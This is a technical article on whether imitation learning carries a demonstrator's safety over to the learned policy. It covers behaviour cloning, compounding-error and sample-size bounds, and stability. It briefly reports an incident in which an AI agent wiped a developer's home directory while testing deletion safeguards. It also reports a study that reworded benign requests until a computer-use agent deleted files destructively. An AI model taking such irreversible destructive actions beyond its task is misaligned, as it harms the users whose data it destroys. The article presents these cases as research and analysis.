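# When imitating safe demonstrations yields a safe learned policy

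## What does it mean for a demonstrator's safety to transfer?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. Engineers use it when good behavior is easier to demonstrate than to reward with a formula, or when, as Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, training by trial and error would be unsafe. They have used it to steer road vehicles, move robot arms and train language models to operate software. Many also hope that a system that copies a careful demonstrator will itself be careful, but whether it will be depends on certain conditions.

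The demonstrator is the person, hand-written controller or trained model whose behaviour was recorded. At each step, the demonstrator faces a state, the situation as the system observes it, and takes an action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state s an action or, more generally, a probability π(a | s) for each action a. One run of the task produces a trajectory s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T, where the horizon T is the number of decisions. Training on the demonstrator's trajectories yields the learned policy.

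For a vehicle that must stay in its lane, the state is the current camera image and the action is a steering angle. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000. Another example is a software agent, a language model with access to a computer's command line, whose user asks it to free disk space without deleting important files. It may need only twenty commands, but a single wrong one can destroy years of work. An August 2026 news story, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, describes a similar loss. A developer wanted a script to clear temporary files that other agents had left behind, and during a safety test of the script, Claude wiped his data folder and a week of work. The incident illustrates the harm such an agent can cause, though it isn't evidence about imitation itself.

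The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a set of questions with known answers. The learner cuts the trajectories into M separate pairs of state and action and looks for the policy that gives the demonstrator's actions the highest probability, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\log \pi(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The loss is large wherever the policy gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the loss often uses the squared difference between the policy's angle and the demonstrator's instead of the logarithm of the probability. Neither version includes a term for the harm an action causes.

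All M states come from runs in which the demonstrator was in control. Once the learned policy acts, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it steers slightly wide, the next image shows the road from an angle the driver seldom had, so its output is less reliable and the vehicle may drift further. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations seen in training and those the learned policy meets when it acts. It can lead to compounding error, in which small mistakes grow. One remedy is on-policy data, which comes from situations the learned policy itself reached. For example, an engineer lets the vehicle drive, and the driver marks what she would have done at each moment.

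Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a modified van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images, which showed the road from many positions and angles. In *ALVINN*, the paper that introduced the system, he warned that a network learning from a human driver would also need to see how to return to the road centre after a mistake. When he moved to live training, a competent driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings showed almost no recoveries, even though her ability to correct a drift was part of what made her driving safe. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and correcting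 the steering direction for each shift. He used geometry to calculate these fourteen extra steering directions because the driver had never been in those positions. The network could then learn a road in about five minutes and drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

### Fine-tuning on transcripts as behaviour cloning

Developers of language agents commonly use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect transcripts of a capable agent or person doing a task and train the model further to reproduce them. The procedure is the same as in robotics, though the vocabulary differs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at turn t as the user's request together with every earlier action and every result the computer has returned. The action is the model's next turn, which may include written reasoning and a tool call. The paper's comparison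 of training methods lists supervised fine-tuning and behaviour cloning in one row, because in both the teacher supplies the states as well as the actions, and every example counts equally.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so one action consists of many small predictions. The logarithm of the probability of a whole message is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

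$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_i \log \pi(a_{t,i} \mid s_t, a_{t,<i}).$$

Predicting the next token well is therefore the same as cloning the next turn. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 30,395 tool-use demonstrations and applies the loss only to tokens that the assistant wrote. Tool outputs stay in the context as part of the state, but the model is not trained to predict them. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a paper on research agents, formats tool outputs as user messages, so ordinary dialogue training serves as imitation learning.

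Two features of the text setting matter for safety. First, the loss does not weight tokens by their consequences. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes web-agent training in which every target token of a response carries the same weight, whether it belongs to the action the computer executes or to filler in the reasoning. For the disk agent, one wrong token in the path of a deletion command can ruin a run that otherwise matches the demonstrator word for word. Second, states almost never repeat exactly, because they contain the full history. A steering policy can rely on similar images calling for similar angles, but two command-line sessions that differ by a single folder name may call for opposite decisions. This makes it much harder to say when a set of transcripts covers a new situation.

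### Three meanings of safety

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. Nearly everyone could accept this description, but it doesn't specify what the limits apply to. Researchers studying imitation apply them to at least three different things, and evidence of safety in one sense may be only weak evidence of safety in another.

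Under the first answer, a policy is safe if the probability of a safety violation over all T decisions in a run stays below some small number δ. A violation means that the run contains at least one forbidden action or state. For the vehicle, a drive with one lane departure is a violation even if the other 5,999 decisions were good. Evidence can come from a theorem that converts copying error into a violation probability, or from complete runs with the learned policy in control, on the mix of tasks it will meet in use. If n independent runs pass without a violation, the 95 per cent upper limit on the violation probability is about 3/n, so support for "less than one in a thousand" takes roughly 3,000 clean runs. A good score on held-out recordings cannot replace these runs. Gao and colleagues point out that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy's actions affect what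 it sees next, and they cite robot-manipulation experiments in which a low validation loss did not guarantee that the robot completed its task.

Control engineers often require something stricter. They define a safe set of states and require every run from an allowed starting point to stay inside it under any disturbance within stated bounds. For the vehicle, the set might contain every position and heading from which it can still keep all four wheels between the lines. No finite number of test drives can prove that a policy meets this requirement, although they can show that it doesn't. A proof requires a model of how the vehicle moves, a bound on disturbances such as wind, and a bound on how far the learned policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the set, including states the demonstrator never visited. The guarantee no longer applies if the tyres grip less well than the model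 assumes.

There are no equations of motion for the disk agent, and the nearest equivalent is a restriction outside the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for the user to review. This can protect the files even when the agent errs, but the protection comes from the file system and does not transfer any of the demonstrator's care to the learned policy.

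Work on language models often defines safety more loosely, as a low tendency to take harmful actions in situations outside the training data. This can be expressed as the average probability of a harmful action across a collection Q of new situations. The tests have to differ deliberately from the training transcripts and include requests that make the harmful action look convenient. To attribute a change to the imitation, the tester also has to run the same tests on the model before fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on the choice of Q, since a model can look safe on one collection and unsafe on another.

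*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search that rewords harmless requests until an agent that operates a computer does damage. Of the 437 rewordings that succeeded against Claude 4.5 Haiku, 100 (23 per cent) belonged to a group in which a call for a "clean" or "minimal" result, or a mention of scarce space, led to destructive deletion. That percentage is not the failure rate for requests to tidy up, because it counts only successful rewordings. A search for failures can show that they exist and what triggers them, but measuring how often they occur in ordinary use requires counting them across ordinary runs.

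A policy can satisfy one definition of safety and fail another. For example, a driving policy that leaves its lane in one out of 10,000 drives meets a limit of one in 1,000, but it doesn't always stay in the safe set. Another policy may be proven safe on dry asphalt but behave badly on ice, where it wasn't trained and the proof doesn't apply.

### What transfer requires

How well a demonstrator's safety transfers depends on how much more often the learned policy causes a violation than the demonstrator does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical study of imitation over long horizons, makes the same kind of comparison. It allows the demonstrator to be any policy, good or bad, and measures how far the learned policy falls short of it. If a demonstrator deletes a needed file in 2 per cent of runs, a perfect copy will do so at the same rate. The demonstrator's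 own record therefore needs checking first, even when the demonstrator is a strong model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that raw transcripts from such models frequently contained malformed tool calls, calls to tools that did not exist, and failures to retry after an error.

A safe demonstrator's safety transfers to the learned policy only if three conditions hold. The policy must copy the demonstrator accurately in the situations the demonstrator visited. Its remaining errors must not grow over a run. The demonstrations must also contain the situations and information on which the demonstrator's safety depended.

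Accuracy is the part that ordinary machine learning addresses most directly. Santana lists reasons why it stays imperfect: the network may be too small to express what the demonstrator does, the recordings are finite, and sensors are noisy. Theorists often avoid the first problem by assuming that some policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator exactly. When no available policy does, the problem is called misspecification. Average accuracy can also be high even when the learner makes errors that matter. For example, a disk agent may agree with its demonstrator on 99 commands in 100 but disagree on the one that decides whether to delete.

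How much an error grows depends on the system as much as on the policy. When the vehicle drifts ten centimetres to the right, a policy that steers back makes the error fade, but one that has learned nothing about that view may let the error grow. Similarly, if the disk agent misreads a folder listing early on, every later command can be wrong. In the worst case, the total loss from small mistakes rises with the square of the horizon, though a stable system, in which nearby runs tend to converge, can keep them small. Some errors, such as an irreversible deletion, do all their damage in one step, so an agent can violate safety even in situations its demonstrator knew well.

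ALVINN's training recordings could lack rare events as well as recoveries. Pomerleau (1992) reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that the network saw few or no passing cars in a typical four-minute training run, and could drive erratically when one appeared. The human driver could handle passing cars but had little occasion to show it in four minutes. After Pomerleau added modelled examples of rare events to the training data, a network that had learned from two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

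Information missing from demonstrations is harder to notice than missing situations, because the recordings can look complete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested agents on eleven tasks in which a command had destructive side effects that its name did not reveal. In one task, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Without the paper's protective file system, no agent reliably prevented the damage. An engineer who had written that script would refuse to run it, but a transcript would record her refusal and not what she knew about the script. Some training pipelines contain a similar gap by design. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) trains agents to repair software. The procedure that builds its training data can consult the correct fix and the test suite, but the student learns only from the visible history. If a transcript includes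 a step that only the hidden fix would justify, the student learns to take such steps without the justification.

For example, suppose a careful engineer frees disk space in many jobs, each with a folder named "backup". In nine jobs out of ten, she knows that the contents exist elsewhere and deletes the folder. In the tenth, she knows that it holds the only copy and leaves it alone. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases, the policy that minimises the behaviour-cloning loss deletes the folder with probability 0.9 in every job. The engineer never destroys a needed file, but the learned policy does so with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per job, even though it reproduces her visible behaviour exactly and no errors have compounded. More recordings of the same kind would not lower that figure. If she ran a command to compare the folder with the originals before each decision, the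 result would appear in the transcript, and the learned policy could use it to decide whether to delete.

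## How likely is a violation when actions are discrete?

Actions are discrete when a policy picks each one from a list, as a language model picks its next token. Two discrete actions either match or differ, so copying errors are easy to count. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and never commits a violation. Suppose also that the learned policy disagrees with her on an average fraction e of the T steps in a run, measured on the states she visits. These assumptions alone limit how often the learned policy can commit a violation when it acts by itself.

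Picture two runs, one with the demonstrator in control and one with the learned policy. Both start in the same state, and the environment responds identically as long as the actions match, so the runs are the same up to the first disagreement. If no disagreement occurs, the learned policy has simply repeated a safe run. A violation therefore requires at least one disagreement, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps:

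$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{disagreement at step } t) = eT.$$

Until the first disagreement, the learned policy meets only states that the demonstrator would also have met, so measuring the disagreement rate e on her states is enough. If she commits a violation with probability q, the limit on the learned policy's violation probability becomes q + eT.

For an agent that frees disk space with twenty commands and agrees with its demonstrator on 99 commands in 100, the limit eT is 20 per cent. A vehicle that chooses among a few fixed steering angles 6,000 times per drive would have to disagree with its demonstrator on fewer than one decision in six million to bring the limit below one violation in 1,000 drives. The true violation probability is often much lower than eT, because many disagreements do no harm, such as listing a folder's contents in a different order from the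 demonstrator.

### Why accumulated cost can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a well-known bound on compounding error that contains T² where the argument above has T. That bound limits the expected extra cost of a run, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the run's cost is the sum over its steps. After its first disagreement, the learned policy may be in states that no recording showed, and it may incur the full cost at every remaining step. The probability of a disagreement is at most eT and at most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most eT². A violation counts only once, however long its effects last, so the bound on its probability has only one factor of T.

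Suppose the vehicle makes one error per million decisions and never returns to the lane after leaving it. It leaves the lane in at most 0.6 per cent of drives. If errors are equally likely throughout the drive, about 3,000 decisions remain on average when one occurs, so the vehicle makes an expected 18 or so decisions per drive outside the lane. On states the demonstrator visits, the same policy would make 0.006 errors per drive.

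*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes accumulate this quickly. A predictor learns to produce the next symbol of a sequence from the previous correct symbol, but in use it relies on its own previous output. The paper's formula fits a string of zeros and ones in which one mistake makes every later symbol wrong until a second mistake flips them back. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 symbols, the expected number of wrong symbols is 4.7, against 0.1 if someone corrected each symbol before the next prediction. The probability of at least one wrong symbol is still below 10 per cent.

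A problem with three states shows that the limit of eT cannot be lowered without further assumptions. The demonstrator moves from the starting state into a good state and stays there. The learned policy takes the wrong first action with probability eT but copies her perfectly in the good state. Only the first of the T steps can go wrong, so the policy's average error on her states is e. The wrong action leads to a bad state with no exit, so the policy ends up there with probability exactly eT.

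### Mistakes that the demonstrator could undo

Most real mistakes are less final than that. Ross and colleagues define u as the largest increase in expected remaining cost when the learned policy takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over. If the learned policy disagrees with her on a fraction ε of the states that it reaches itself, its expected extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. When she can get back to familiar states within a few steps, a property called recoverability, u stays small however long the run is. When she can't, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

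The same theorem applies to violations if a run costs 1 when it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Then u is the largest rise in the violation probability that one wrong action can cause, and it never exceeds 1. Suppose that after any single steering error, a competent driver who took over would still leave the lane with probability 0.001. A policy that errs on 1 per cent of its decisions over a 6,000-step drive then has a violation probability of at most 0.001 × 6,000 × 0.01, or 6 per cent. Without the factor u, the bound would be 60, which doesn't constrain a probability because it is greater than 1. If an agent can delete the only copy of a file, u is 1 and the bound is just the error rate times the number of steps.

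The theorem requires the error rate on the states the learned policy visits, so we need on-policy data to estimate it. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, a training method that collects such data.

### Treating each run as one observation

All of these limits assume a known error rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption can make behaviour cloning look worse than it is. On the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration. The example shows how much harm a policy with a given error rate could do, but not how large an error remains after training on n demonstrations.

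Foster and colleagues answered it for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The logarithm of the probability of a whole run is the sum of the logarithms for its actions, plus a part that depends only on the environment and is the same for every policy. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy under which the n recorded runs, each taken as a whole, are most probable. To compare policies at this level, the paper uses the squared Hellinger distance between their probabilities for complete runs τ:

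$$D^2 = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{\hat P(\tau)} - \sqrt{P^*(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

Here P* belongs to the demonstrator and P̂ to the learned policy. D² is 0 if they produce every run with the same probability, and 2 if they have no possible run in common. Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| their number, and δ the accepted chance of an unrepresentative set of recordings. If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

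$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof is short when Π is finite. For a candidate policy at distance D from the demonstrator, consider the ratio of each recorded run's probability under the candidate to its probability under the demonstrator. The square root of this ratio has expected value 1 − D²/2. The candidate can match or beat the demonstrator's policy on the training loss only if the product of all n square roots is at least 1, which happens with probability at most (1 − D²/2)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nD²/2). Adding up this probability for all the candidates and setting the total equal to δ gives the bound. The horizon is absent from the bound because a run counts as one observation whether it has twenty steps or 6,000.

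Foster and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of reward. The step from there to violations, and the figures that follow from it, are not in their paper. Let B be the set of runs that contain a violation, with probability q under the demonstrator and p under the learned policy. If the square roots of the probabilities of the runs in B are the coordinates of a vector, the vector for the demonstrator has length √q and the vector for the learned policy has length √p. The lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them, which here is at most D. Hence

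$$\sqrt{p} \le \sqrt{q} + D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \left(\sqrt{q} + D\right)^2.$$

If the demonstrator never commits a violation, p is at most D². Unlike the first-disagreement argument, this one also works for a demonstrator who acts randomly. Foster and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss of reward may shrink only as 1/√n when the demonstrator is random, but can shrink as 1/n when the demonstrator is deterministic. For violations, the slower part of the bound is the term 2√q·D in the expanded square, which vanishes when q is 0. An engineer can therefore vary her methods from job to job without losing the faster rate, as long as she stays safe every time.

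Longer runs can still make training harder. Foster and colleagues allow for training that stops before reaching the lowest achievable loss. If the final loss is above that minimum by an average of ε per recorded run, the bound on D² increases by 2ε, and the constant in its other term also grows. For transcripts of 2,000 tokens, an excess loss of only 0.000005 per token adds up to 0.01 per run, and the 2ε term then raises the limit on the violation probability by two percentage points.

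The choice of loss also matters. A policy that matches a deterministic demonstrator on every recorded action achieves a similar rate without any logarithm. But Foster and colleagues show that the factor of T can return if training minimises the number of mismatches and still leaves a few.

### How many demonstrations a rare catastrophe requires

Suppose log|Π| is 100, δ is 0.01 and the learner has 10,000 demonstrations from someone who never commits a violation. Then log(|Π|/δ) is about 104.6, and the violation probability is at most 2 × 104.6 / 10,000, or about 2 per cent. That may be acceptable if a violation means a badly named file. If it means losing years of work, the developer might want a limit of one in a million, which takes about 209 million demonstrations. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many demonstrations.

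The demonstrator's own violation rate also matters at this scale. If she commits one violation per million runs, the same 209 million demonstrations limit the learned policy's rate to at most four per million, because √q and D are both 0.001 and the limit is (√q + D)².

Setting log|Π| to 100 is also optimistic, because it means 144 bits are enough to single out one policy from the set. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has log|Π| of about 11 billion if every setting counts as a separate policy, and a limit of 2 per cent would then take about a trillion demonstrations. Large networks usually learn from far less data than such counts suggest, so the formula is a poor estimate of the actual risk for any particular network. It is more useful for showing how the need for data grows as the tolerated risk shrinks.

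Part of that need for demonstrations remains no matter how small the set of policies is. For example, a hazard might arise in one ordinary run per million, and two candidate policies might differ only in how they respond to it. A million demonstrations have a 37 per cent chance of never containing the hazard, in which case no training method can determine from them which response is right. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved a formal lower bound with the same 1/n rate, using only two states, two actions and two policies. The bound holds even when the learner may consult the demonstrator during its own runs and the demonstrator could easily recover from any mistake.

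Their lower bound is a worst case, so interaction can still help in some environments. The paper also constructs an environment with a state where the demonstrator's action reveals which policy she follows. She never visits that state, so recordings of her don't help, but a learner that goes there and asks her what to do needs only a handful of runs. Engineers gain in a similar way when they stage a rare hazard instead of waiting for it to occur. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts the states the demonstrator has to label, and proves that interaction can require fewer of them than behaviour cloning when actions are discrete, the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner can represent her policy.

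### What the limit assumes

The set Π has to stay small as runs get longer, which usually means that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Take a task with 100 states, four actions and twenty steps. If one rule covers all the steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible deterministic policies, and with 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01 the limit is about 3 per cent. If each step needs its own rule, log|Π| is twenty times larger and the limit rises to about 56 per cent. Language models share their parameters across steps, as do nearly all networks trained by imitation.

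Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks in which the right action may change from step to step. They showed that for any learner, there is a task with |S| states on which its expected loss of total reward is at least of order |S|T²/n, even if it can query the demonstrator during learning. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so in the worst case no method improves on it by more than a constant factor. The difficulty comes from states that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where its own actions would lead. For a deterministic demonstrator, knowing how the environment responds to each action reduces the factor T² to at most T^(3/2). The method that achieves this copies the demonstrator in states she visited and elsewhere chooses actions that lead to a mix of states similar to hers.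 These results don't contradict those of Foster and colleagues, because allowing a separate rule for each step makes log|Π| grow with T.

The environment must also be the same in training and use, including the mix of starting situations and the responses to each action. If an agent learned from requests to tidy up test machines but its users then ask it to tidy up production servers, the formula sets no limit on its violations, however many demonstrations it had. The actions must be discrete too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that with continuous actions, neither the logarithmic loss nor a count of mismatches is enough for imitating a deterministic demonstrator in a deterministic system.

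### Experiments on longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction about the horizon on four simulated tasks. In each, they recorded runs of a trained neural network and used the logarithmic loss to train a second network from random starting weights. Both networks had the same architecture, so the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy. They then varied the length of the runs and the number of demonstrations, and measured the regret, the difference in average reward between the demonstrator and the learned policy. They scaled the rewards so that length alone did not increase a run's total reward.

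Two of the tasks stay equally hard as runs get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, regret stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell somewhat in Beamrider. The researchers suggest that Beamrider's regret fell because longer demonstrations contain more examples. Regret rose slightly with the horizon in the third task, in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles.

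The fourth task most resembles a safety violation, because one mistake makes the whole run fail. A small language model has to close a sequence of nested brackets in the correct order, and it earns 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. Regret therefore equals the increase in the probability of failure, and it grew with the length of the sequence. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the demonstrator network's weight matrices. The logarithm of the product rose with length, much more than it did for the car. This fits the theory, in which a larger Π raises the limit, though the measure is indirect. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent's failure rate will stay the same when its tasks get longer.

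In Walker2d, the researchers also checked whether a policy's loss on held-out recordings predicts how well it performs. During one training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, a lower logarithmic loss went with a higher reward. The relationship was weaker with a squared-error loss, and some policies with nearly the same loss earned quite different rewards. None of these experiments measured rare events, and a policy that matches its demonstrator's average reward to within 1 per cent could still fail completely in one run out of 200.

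### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

A small model trained on a larger model's transcripts may be unable to represent the larger model's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of misspecification, along with demonstrators who have information the learner lacks. The engineer who knows which backup folders hold the only copy has such information.

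Misspecification can cause an error that grows with the run length T. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that even when Π contains a policy within squared distance ε² of the demonstrator, minimizing the logarithmic loss can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant.

A made-up choice between two policies shows how this can happen. The demonstrator is deterministic and safe, and each run has 2,000 tokens. Policy A copies her perfectly except in one run out of 10,000, where it gives each of her tokens a probability of 0.1. Its average loss per run is 0.0001 × 2,000 × log 10, or about 0.46. Policy B commits a violation in 30 per cent of runs and copies her perfectly in the rest. It gives each of her runs a probability of 0.7, so its average loss is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. With enough data, training selects B, although A commits a violation in at most one run out of 10,000.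 The loss adds up A's 2,000 poor predictions in the rare run, but that run counts as at most one violation. If Π also contained the demonstrator's own policy, that policy would have zero loss and training would select it.

Rohatgi and colleagues looked for training methods that avoid this. When the developer can see the probabilities that the demonstrator gave to its own tokens, as is often possible when the demonstrator is a larger model, mixing them into the loss prevents a few near-zero probabilities from dominating. But the factor of T remains, and in the worst case no method that trains by adding up separate losses for each step can avoid it, although their proof uses a mismatch exponentially small in T.

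The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, removes the factor of T by comparing the probabilities that policies assign to whole runs, with a function that limits how much any single run counts. It would select A in the example. But it must find the policy whose worst comparison with any other policy is best, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical for large sets of policies. They also proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to its guarantee in general, even for a simplified class of language models. A developer can still use the method to choose among a handful of policies produced by ordinary training, since that requires only comparing each pair on held-out demonstrations.

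## When does stability keep an imitator near a safe trajectory?

A learned policy that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the demonstrator's angle exactly, so nearly every step counts as a disagreement, and a limit based on counting disagreements is useless. Safety depends instead on whether small differences in steering add up to a large distance from the demonstrator's path.

In a one-dimensional example, let d(t) be the vehicle's sideways distance in metres from the path the demonstrator would have driven. Copying error pushes the vehicle one more centimetre to the same side at every decision:

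$$d(t+1) = \rho\, d(t) + 0.01, \qquad d(0) = 0.$$

ρ is the fraction of the existing deviation that remains after one step. It is below 1 if the policy steers back towards the path and above 1 if the policy steers further away. Suppose the vehicle leaves its lane once the deviation exceeds 0.2 metres.

| ρ | Deviation after 50 steps | First step outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 m | never |
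| 0.99 | 0.39 m | 23 |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 21 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 m | 12 |

When ρ is below 1, the deviation stays under 0.01/(1 − ρ) metres however long the drive lasts. This bound is 0.1 metres for ρ = 0.9 but 1 metre for ρ = 0.99, so a stable system can still leave its lane. The vehicle stays in its lane if the error per step is at most 2 centimetres for ρ = 0.9, or 2 millimetres for ρ = 0.99. For ρ = 1.1, the tolerable error depends on the length of the drive and is about 0.17 millimetres for 50 steps and 0.0015 millimetres for 100.

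### Bounding the deviation

The same reasoning works for more complicated systems if we treat the learned policy as the demonstrator plus a disturbance. Let f be the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, π* the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the learned one. Then

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \hat\pi(x_t)) = f(x_t, \pi^*(x_t) + w_t), \qquad w_t = \hat\pi(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t).$$

How far the learned policy strays depends on how the demonstrator's closed loop responds to the disturbances w_t. Control theorists have studied such responses for decades.

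The crudest bound assumes only that f and the policies are Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. When the constants L_f for the system and L_π for the policies have a product well above 1, Grönwall's inequality gives, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - x^*_t\| \;\lesssim\; (L_f L_\pi)^T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|w_t\|,$$

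where x*_t is the demonstrator's state at step t from the same start. The bound grows exponentially with the horizon, even for many systems in which deviations actually shrink, because a Lipschitz constant measures the size of a reaction and not its direction. For example, a driver who corrects a tenth of any deviation and one who adds a tenth to it both have a constant of 0.1. From that constant alone, the best available growth factor is 1.1 for both, although the true factor for the first driver is 0.9.

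A useful bound therefore has to assume that deviations fade. Engineers often assume input-to-state stability, which, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, describes how disturbances affect a system that would otherwise settle at an equilibrium. A vehicle in the middle of a drive has no equilibrium to settle at, so research on imitation uses incremental input-to-state stability, which compares two runs with each other. If disturbances w_k act on the first run and none act on the second, the property requires

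$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - x'_0\|, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k<t}\|w_k\|\Big).$$

The function β bounds the effect of the gap between the two starting states, and it shrinks to zero over time. The function γ bounds the effect of the disturbances. It is zero when there are none and increases with the largest one. An imitator and its demonstrator start in the same state, so only γ matters. In the lane example with ρ = 0.9, γ(w) is 10w, so an error of 0.01 gives the ceiling of 0.1 metres. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

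Because γ depends on the largest disturbance, a single error made early on has the same bound as an error repeated at every step. Adding up the deviations over a run then introduces an unnecessary factor of T. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, avoid this with a property called incremental gain stability, which compares totals. Writing Δ_t for the gap between the two runs at step t, it requires

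$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \min\big(\|\Delta_t\|, \|\Delta_t\|^a\big) \;\le\; \zeta\|\Delta_0\|^{\alpha} + \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max\big(\|w_t\|, \|w_t\|^b\big).$$

The left side adds up the gaps. A gap larger than 1 counts in full, while a smaller one is raised to the power a, where a is at least 1. On the right, the constants ζ and α set the allowance for different starting states. The last term is the total disturbance multiplied by the gain γ, which is now a fixed number. The exponent b gives extra weight to disturbances larger than 1, but the paper sets b to 1 in its main results, which removes the extra weight.

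The parameter a describes how well the system corrects small gaps. In the lane example with ρ = 0.9, a is 1 and the gain is 10, because one push of a centimetre adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 centimetres to the total deviation. If a is 2, a gap of 0.1 counts only as 0.01, so the same total disturbance allows small gaps to last much longer. Tu and colleagues give a family of systems in which this happens:

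$$x_{t+1} = \big(1 - \eta\, s(x_t)\big)\,x_t + \eta w_t, \qquad s(x) = \frac{|x|^p}{1+|x|^p},$$

with a small step size η and a = 1 + p. The pull back towards zero, whose strength is s(x), weakens as x approaches zero, and it does so more sharply when p is large. If the demonstrator stays at zero and the imitator makes a constant error of 0.01, the formula gives a final deviation of about 0.11 for p = 1, 0.22 for p = 2 and 0.47 for p = 5. The deviation is bounded in each case, but only the first stays within 0.2.

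### How many demonstrations are enough

Tu and colleagues then ask how many demonstrations n are needed to keep the expected total difference in actions below ε, counted over the states that the learned policy itself visits. For a policy with k adjustable parameters, leaving out constants that don't depend on n, T or ε, the answer for their version of behaviour cloning is

$$n \;\gtrsim\; k\,\frac{T^{\,2a(1-1/a^2)}}{\varepsilon^{2a}}.$$

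When a is 1, the exponent of T is zero, so the requirement is k/ε² for any horizon. This covers contracting systems, in which any two undisturbed runs approach each other exponentially. When a is 2, the requirement becomes kT³/ε⁴. Doubling the horizon takes eight times as many demonstrations, and halving ε takes sixteen times as many, compared with four times as many for a contracting system. The requirement grows more slowly than the horizon only if a is below about 1.28.

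This result requires both the demonstrator and the learned policy to form incrementally gain stable closed loops with the same constants, so it doesn't apply to ordinary behaviour cloning, where only the demonstrator is assumed to be stable. The learned policy must be stable because each disturbance w_t is the difference between the two policies in a state that the learned policy visits, while the recordings contain only the demonstrator's states. If the learned policy's loop is stable, we can instead treat the demonstrator as the learned policy plus a disturbance. That disturbance is the difference between the policies in the demonstrator's states, which we can measure from the recordings, and the same inequality limits how far apart the two runs can get.

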